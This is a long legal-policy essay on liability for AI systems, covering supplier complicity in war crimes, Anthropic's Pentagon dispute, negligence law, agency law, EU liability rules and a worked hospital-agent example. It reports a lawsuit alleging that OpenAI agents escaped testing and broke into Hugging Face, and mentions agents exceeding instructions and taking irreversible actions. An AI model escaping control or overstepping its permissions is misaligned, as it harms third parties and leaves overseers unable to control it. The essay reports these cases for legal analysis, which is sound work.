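Company staff can be guilty of war crimes even though the ICC cannot try their companies. *Of Code and Consequence* recounts that states rejected a proposal to give the court jurisdiction over companies, but that judges had already convicted individual industrialists in the Zyklon B case. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, who owned a firm that supplied poison gas to concentration camps, and his deputy Karl Weinbacher. It found that both men had known what the gas was for. It acquitted a technician, Joachim Drosihn, who had no influence over the sales.

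Modern courts differ on how much a supplier must know or intend. Under customary law, knowingly giving substantial help to a crime is enough, even if the help came long before the crime. The Rome Statute's rule on assistance covers people who act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that sells software for profit rarely has that purpose. Hassan and Osman, in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, argue that people who provide the means for crimes are "highly likely" to be responsible under this rule. That claim seems too confident when applied to ordinary suppliers. Prosecutors may do better with another provision, which covers people who contribute to a group's crimes knowing what the group intends. Coco gives the example of a supplier that keeps maintaining an AI system while knowing that the client plans to use the system for crimes.

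Assistance is criminal only if there is a crime to assist. In the printing-shop case, the supplier's false figure made the operator's mistake more excusable. If the operator and the commander are both innocent as a result, the supplier's staff cannot be accomplices. But if an employee deliberately rigged the software to select civilians, a court could treat that employee as the perpetrator and the software as the weapon. Exaggerated sales claims are mostly a matter for contract, fraud and civil liability law.

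Suppliers increasingly stay involved after the sale. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026) notes that many AI products need constant monitoring and updates during use, and that militaries without enough technical knowledge will depend on the supplier's advice. An engineer who receives weekly reports of misidentified clinics can no longer claim ignorance. Close involvement also brings physical danger, because people and property that contribute to the fighting can lose their protection from attack. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, although the centres also provided many civilian services.

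### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can try to restrict how its product is used by contract. The American military began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In early 2026, Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of American citizens, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*.

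The government responded on 27 February and 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon signed a contract with OpenAI instead.

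The courts disagreed about the designation. The California court called the government's record "slim" and set the designation aside in August. In a separate case on 25 September, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

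The Pentagon's supporters argue that elected governments, not their contractors, should decide on lawful military uses. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a vendor of essential software keeping control over lawful uses, because the military then can't be sure the software will be available during an operation. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

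Whoever wins, the dispute suggests that contract limits are a fragile protection for civilians, because the customer can change suppliers and the supplier can revise its limits. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) traces how OpenAI revised its policy to permit some defence work, and concludes that the limits on AI in war increasingly depend on company policy. Civilians are not parties to these contracts and usually cannot enforce them.

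The two restrictions would also have done little about targeting recommendations. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Claude alongside Maven in the strikes on Iran. People formally approved those strikes, so a ban on autonomous warfare might not have covered them.

The punishment could also discourage suppliers from asking questions. Criminal law gives a supplier's staff a reason to stop helping a client once they learn of its crimes. If the supplier might lose its other customers by withdrawing, managers may prefer not to find out how the client uses the product.

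Contracts may protect civilians better when the military sets the terms. Bruun and Goussac recommend terms that require suppliers to disclose information relevant to humanitarian law. If the supplier had been required to hand over all test results, the military would have known about the 85% figure before anyone used the system.

### The records an investigator needs

Responsibility depends on who knew what, so investigators need more than the software's final score. In the printing-shop case, they would need at least these records:

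| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Why did the system propose the shop? | Model version, settings, score, and the date and source of each input |
| What did the operator see and do? | The screen as displayed, any warnings, files opened, time spent, and reasons for approval |
| What did the commander know about errors? | The staff sample, who received it, and the order lowering the minimum score |
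| What did the supplier know and disclose? | Full test results, sales claims, fault reports and updates |
| What happened in the strike? | Weapon data, video, the expected casualties and the later investigation |

Human Rights Watch points out that an output can be opaque because the model's reasoning is unreadable, or because users lack information due to trade secrets, official secrecy or poor documentation. Records cannot make the reasoning readable, but they can supply much of the other missing information, provided the contract gives investigators access to the supplier's files.

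The military must save each recommendation when the system makes it. If the developer retrains the model a week later, the new version may give the same target a different score. If the system is a language model, asking it afterwards why it made a recommendation generates a new explanation, which may not match what caused the original output. Investigators therefore need the original inputs and output, and a preserved copy of the model. The storage burden is small, since 1,000 targets a day at 100 megabytes per file would take up 100 gigabytes daily.

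Several American bills would require some record-keeping. Senator Kelly's would cover the military's targeting decisions, and Senator Gillibrand's would require documentation and audits for high-consequence uses of AI. But Just Security finds that the bills offer little guidance on what records the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. Most of them also focus on technical failures, and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of people relying too heavily on the software. By most accounts Maven did not malfunction at Minab, so a register of technical faults might not include that strike.

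Detailed logs can also protect the people they describe. They might show that an operator asked for more time and a superior refused, or that a warning never appeared on the screen. An office outside the chain of command should hold a copy, because the officers involved may have reasons to get rid of theirs.

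## What duty of care do AI agents and their operators owe outside war?

In civil law, an honest mistake is often no defence. The operator who approved the strike on the printing shop could avoid a war crimes conviction by showing a sincere belief that it was a rocket store, but someone who injures a neighbour through a sincere but careless mistake usually has to pay damages. Under the law of negligence, which covers most accidental harm, courts ask whether the person took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Courts therefore have to decide how much checking is enough, a question that also arises under the law of armed conflict.

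### A sunken barge and a missing radio

American lawyers often answer with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944, two men from a tug adjusted the lines that held six barges to a Manhattan pier, and soon afterwards the barges broke loose. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, and later made up a story to explain the absence. The *Anna C* sank with its cargo of flour.

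Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger grows in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that an attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight. The owner recovered the full cost of the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented, but bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

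The formula resembles Wolf's reading of "feasible", which weighs the harm a precaution would prevent against its drawbacks. It works best for a precaution that removes the whole risk. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so it is better to compare the burden with the reduction in expected harm. The formula also needs a common unit for lives and money, which is one of the obstacles to computing proportionality. Civil courts partly solve this problem by putting a monetary value on injuries when they award damages. Few juries do the calculation, however, and judges normally ask them what a reasonable person would have done.

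A defendant can be liable for omitting a precaution even if nobody else in the business takes it, as Hand explained in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Radio forecasts would have sent the tugs to shelter, but the owner had not supplied radios, and the crews' private sets did not work. Only one tug line supplied its boats with radios. The court still held the owner liable, because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

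The principle went further than the case required, since some tugs had radios and no settled custom existed. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand left open whether custom should decide if attendants had to stay aboard at night. Even so, a developer who skips a cheap and proven safeguard cannot count on being excused because competitors skipped it too. The safeguard must be proven, however, and some checks on AI agents are so new that nobody knows how many errors they catch, whereas tug owners in 1928 could easily find out whether a radio worked.

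### Agents, principals and tools

An AI agent is software that acts towards a goal without a person approving each action. In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of, and under the control of, another person, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, requires agents to act with the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. Agents who claim special skills must meet the standard of people with those skills. All agents must also stay within their authority and pass on information the principal would want. For example, a property manager who learns that a boiler is unsafe must tell the owner, even if the contract doesn't mention boilers.

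Agents owe these duties to their principals. A passer-by injured by a boiler explosion relies on ordinary negligence law instead. If an employee's carelessness caused the explosion, the passer-by can usually sue both the employee and the employer. The employer may also be liable for hiring or supervising the employee badly.

The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the people who use it, not as an agent in this sense. A practical reason is that a program has no money to pay damages, so a judgment against it would be worthless to the victim. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern law regulates even companies by regulating the people who act for them. The paper also cites a 2014 New York court opinion observing that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties.

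In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose keeping the duties on people but changing how courts measure their conduct. Many rules make liability depend on what someone knew or intended. If a program intends nothing, a company that replaces its staff with software might escape those rules. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Where the law now requires proof of knowledge or recklessness, they would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If a program does work that calls for the highest level of care, such as a trustee's, the company using it must meet that level.

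If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a named person, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested and filtered the output, and warned users. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the program lied. Warning users would not excuse a careless design. Users would also have a duty to take reasonable steps to check the record before publishing it.

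Ayres and Balkin justify their position by arguing that the law often requires proof of intent in order to protect human freedom. Speakers who could be punished for every innocent error would censor themselves, but a program has no freedom to lose. Its developers and users do, however, and a company that fears liability for each careless output may block lawful and useful ones as well. Ayres and Balkin reply that the public's interest in hearing something has never excused a speaker who maliciously defames someone.

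An objective standard could require more of an AI agent than of a person doing the same job. If a clerk would need an hour to compare a record with five other sources, the check may cost more than it is worth. An agent might do it in a second for a fraction of a cent, and when the burden is that low, Hand's formula requires the check even for small risks. An agent's speed is therefore a reason to expect more checking in civil law, although militaries may cite speed as a reason to check less.

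### Should the software itself have duties?

O'Keefe and colleagues would place legal duties directly on AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They want the law to require developers to design these agents to obey a broad set of laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its user only within the law, and would refuse illegal orders. They think programmers no longer need to translate a few rules into code, as earlier scholars imagined, because language models can read statutes and court decisions directly.

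*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) presents a requirement that AI agents obey the law as an addition to the liability of developers and users, most useful where that liability is weak. For example, officials and governments are often immune from lawsuits. A human official ordered to do something illegal might refuse, but an AI agent built only to follow orders would not. The paper traces the argument to agency law, which assumes that human agents must obey the law themselves and answer for breaking it. This duty stops principals from profiting by having someone else do the harm.

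Critics doubt that a duty means much if its bearer cannot suffer consequences. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan argues that legal personhood for AI is neither necessary nor sufficient. She observes that the law has recognised non-human persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but always through human officeholders who can be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such person behind it. This objection is stronger against personhood than against O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, because a regulator could enforce a design requirement against the developer without punishing the agent.

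A harder problem is that the laws were written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action may be harmless when one person does it but damaging when software does it at superhuman speed or scale. Obeying every existing law would not prevent that damage. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly suggests a legal fiction that would help courts trace fault to people.

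The duty of care is also hard to meet for an agent that is good only at following rules. Such an agent can obey a specific prohibition like "do not open other people's accounts", but taking reasonable care requires it to notice what could go wrong, estimate how likely that is and find a sensible precaution. It could obey every specific law and still delete a company's only copy of its records because it never checked for a backup.

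*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) focuses on identifying who is legally responsible for an AI agent. Existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms as the agent worked, and the responsible party could revoke the agent's authority.

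They also reject the defence that nobody could have predicted what an agent would do. In published incidents, agents have exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions. A defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen, so an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This argument seems sound for harms that resemble the published incidents. But if "an agent did something unexpected" counts as a kind of harm, every accident involving an agent is foreseeable, and courts would have to rely on the other parts of the negligence test to limit liability.

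A victim could use a register to find out whom to sue, but it would not help a court decide how careful the agent should have been. Criminals would also have no reason to register their agents. Blycha and colleagues suggest that organisations admit only registered agents to their systems, which would help only if most organisations did so. They leave open whether operators should face strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and warn that operators who cannot manage or insure the risk may stop using agents. The case for strict liability is that courts would not have to decide what a reasonable agent would have done, and that operators who pay for every accident have a financial reason to take each precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

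### What courts and legislators have done so far

The best-known decision about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia issued in 2024. The airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay. According to Blycha and colleagues, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts. Ayres and Balkin would reach the same result.

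Suppliers may share the responsibility. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent (*Mobley v. Workday*). The ruling concerned discrimination law and did not decide whether the claim was correct. If the claim succeeds, the legal agent will be Workday, not its software.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends the rules on defective products to software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Manufacturers are liable without proof of fault if a product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. In judging this, courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A company that sells another developer's agent under its own name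 counts as the manufacturer and cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

The new rules on evidence resemble the Mekele commission's approach to a state that withheld its records. A claimant who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut either presumption.

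The directive lets people claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that are not used for work. Companies cannot claim for their own losses. If an agent empties someone's bank account, the directive may not cover the loss, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear losses caused by their AI agents. Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that the science of the time could not have revealed the defect.

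In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new law, while centre-right members said the AI Act was enough. The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak wants the new law to cover testing and development. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that recent incidents have drawn attention to harm during testing. The product liability rules may not cover such harm, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

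The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is hurt. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, reject an output and stop the system. In general, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. But the Commission had proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. According to Stanciuc, the resulting package delayed a core part of the Act. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

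American rules on medical software depend partly on whether a clinician can check the advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations rather than rely mainly on the software. In 2022, US Food and Drug Administration guidance excluded software for urgent decisions from the exemption, partly because clinicians might not have time for such a review. Under this approach, a system that leaves its users no time to disagree needs more testing before use. None of the Senate's military AI bills clearly ties testing requirements to the time users have to disagree.

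### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Its caption cites no negligence law, but much of its argument would also fit a negligence claim.

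The state alleges that the attack, which lasted about two and a half days by its account, was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards during testing and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the probability of harm in Hand's formula was far from negligible, and OpenAI could have known this from its own records.

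Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the state had singled out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. His point about other labs resembles the tug owner's defence in *The T.J. Hooper*. If every lab knew of the danger, that would tend to show the danger was foreseeable, but not whether better containment was available at reasonable cost.

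No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Florida's attorney general had also sued OpenAI in June, under consumer-protection and common law. Both states have sued the company without having to treat an AI model as a defendant.

### Article 57 as steps for an agent

The precautions in Article 57 can be rewritten for an agent about to take a consequential action, such as deleting records, moving money or shutting down a machine.

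| Duty in war | What a civilian agent would do | What its operator would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Constant care | Look for people its work could harm, including people outside the task | Tests, monitoring and current data |
| Verify | Confirm from an independent source that it has the right account, file or machine | Access to that source, and time to consult it |
| Choose the least harmful means | Prefer an action that is narrower or easier to undo | Backups and limited permissions |
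| Refrain | Leave the action undone if its expected harm is too great | Clear limits, and someone who can decide hard cases |
| Cancel or suspend | Stop when new facts undermine the reason for acting | A working stop control and live information |
| Warn | Tell the people affected early enough for them to respond | Contact details and a way to receive replies |

The third column matters because an agent can take a precaution only if its operator has made it possible. An agent without access to a second source cannot verify anything independently. It can still decline to act, but a customer may then switch to a less careful agent. An instruction to "be careful" is weak evidence that an operator took reasonable care, because the instruction alone doesn't give the agent the means to take precautions.

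The order of the steps also helps, because looking for a safer option first can make a difficult judgment unnecessary, as in the drone workshop example.

### Isolating part of a hospital network

A hypothetical agent defends a hospital's computers. It detects unusual traffic that looks like ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) and prepares to cut off part of the network. The alarm has a 10% chance of being false. A wrong isolation would cause 50 units of harm through delayed tests, cancelled operations and extra work for staff. The agent could first ask the technician on duty whether planned maintenance explains the traffic. Asking would impose a burden of 2 units and reduce the risk of a wrong isolation from 10% to 2%.

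Without the check, the expected loss from a wrong isolation is 0.10 × 50, or 5 units. With it, the expected loss is 0.02 × 50, or 1 unit. The check reduces the expected loss by 4 units and imposes a burden of 2, so the duty of care requires it. The duty would not require a check with a burden of 4.5 units, even though that is less than the original expected loss of 5, because the check would still leave 1 unit of expected loss.

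The answer changes with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Harm the check prevents | Burden of the check | Is it due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| The alarm is more reliable, so the check cuts the risk only from 2% to 1% | 0.5 | 2 | No |
| The equipment serves intensive care, and a wrong isolation costs 500 | 40 | 2 | Yes |
| A real attack would do 3 more units of damage during the check | 4 | 4.7 | No |

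In the last row, the alarm is right 90% of the time, so waiting adds 0.9 × 3, or 2.7 units, to the burden. But the agent should not simply skip the check, because it may be able to block file transfers for a few minutes while it asks the technician. If blocking them adds 0.3 units to the burden and reduces the damage during the delay from 3 units to 1, the total burden is 2 + 0.3 + (0.9 × 1), or 3.2 units, which is low enough that the check is required again.

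Who should take a precaution also depends on scale. Suppose the developer could build an automatic link to hospitals' maintenance calendars for 300 units, and that the link would save the same 4 units per decision at almost no running cost. One hospital facing one such decision a year would have little reason to build it. If 500 such hospitals use the agent, the link would save 2,000 units a year, so the developer should build it. A court that looked only at the hospital's choices would miss the most valuable precaution.

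The figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain, but a hospital could estimate them better than a commander can estimate military advantage. It can count false alarms, measure how long technicians take to reply, and ask doctors what happens when a system goes down. It should then set different rules for different equipment in advance, instead of leaving the agent to invent values for patients' safety during an attack.

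Other duties apply after the check. If the technician confirms the attack, the agent should disconnect only the infected machines if that would contain the attack. It should warn the wards before their screens go blank, through a channel the intruder cannot read. If a nurse reports that an infusion pump depends on the connection, the agent should delay cutting that link, or restore it, while someone switches to a manual method.

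### Where the comparison with war breaks down

The law of armed conflict permits a commander to knowingly kill civilians if their deaths are not excessive compared with the military advantage. Civil law does not similarly let an operator trade a bystander's life for its own gain. It does tolerate risk, and a car maker may sell cars even though it can predict that some people will die in them. But drivers choose to drive, regulators set safety standards, and victims can sue. A hospital can likewise agree to use an AI agent, but its patients may not know that the agent exists.

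Civil law can also separate whether an action was justified from who pays for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that staying was prudent but made the shipowner pay for the damage. An AI agent's operator may likewise be right to accept some damage to others in an emergency and still owe them money. The law of armed conflict, by contrast, does not normally entitle civilians to compensation when a lawful attack destroys their homes.

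Ordinary negligence law does not always go that far. Even with the check, two in 100 of the hospital agent's isolations would be wrong. A patient injured by one of them might get nothing in a negligence claim, because the hospital took reasonable care. Strict liability would require the operator or manufacturer to compensate the patient anyway. This is a strong argument for strict liability when the people exposed to an agent did not choose it and gain little from its use.

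Holding back is also legally safer in war than in a hospital. A commander in doubt can hold fire without breaking the rules on targeting, but a hospital has a duty to protect its patients. If its agent detects ransomware spreading and does nothing because it is only 90% sure, the inaction may be negligent. Doing nothing when in doubt is therefore a poor general rule for civilian agents, which need to compare the harm from acting with the harm from waiting. In many cases they need to take a small, reversible step while they find out more.

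The law of war and the law of negligence also treat inexperience differently. The Mekele commission made allowance for Eritrea's untrained crews because Eritrea had few others. In *Nettleship v. Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one. A start-up that deploys an agent in hospitals could not expect a lower standard just because its engineers were new to medicine. If it cannot meet the normal standard, it should choose less dangerous work.

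The duties to verify, to choose the least harmful means and to stop apply almost unchanged outside war. Civilian operators usually have fewer excuses for neglecting them, because they are not under attack, most of their tasks can wait, and they can often ask the people affected. The duty to warn is stronger, since surprise is seldom a legitimate aim in civilian life. The duty of constant care suits the operator better than the agent, because it includes work done before any particular action, such as choosing the data, setting permissions and watching for failures.

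Proportionality needs the most change outside war. An agent should not let its user's goal outweigh serious injury to outsiders the way military advantage can in war. If every available option could seriously hurt someone, a person with authority over the service should decide, or should have approved a rule for that situation beforehand. An approved rule is essential when nobody may be reachable in time, such as when ransomware is spreading through a hospital ward at night.
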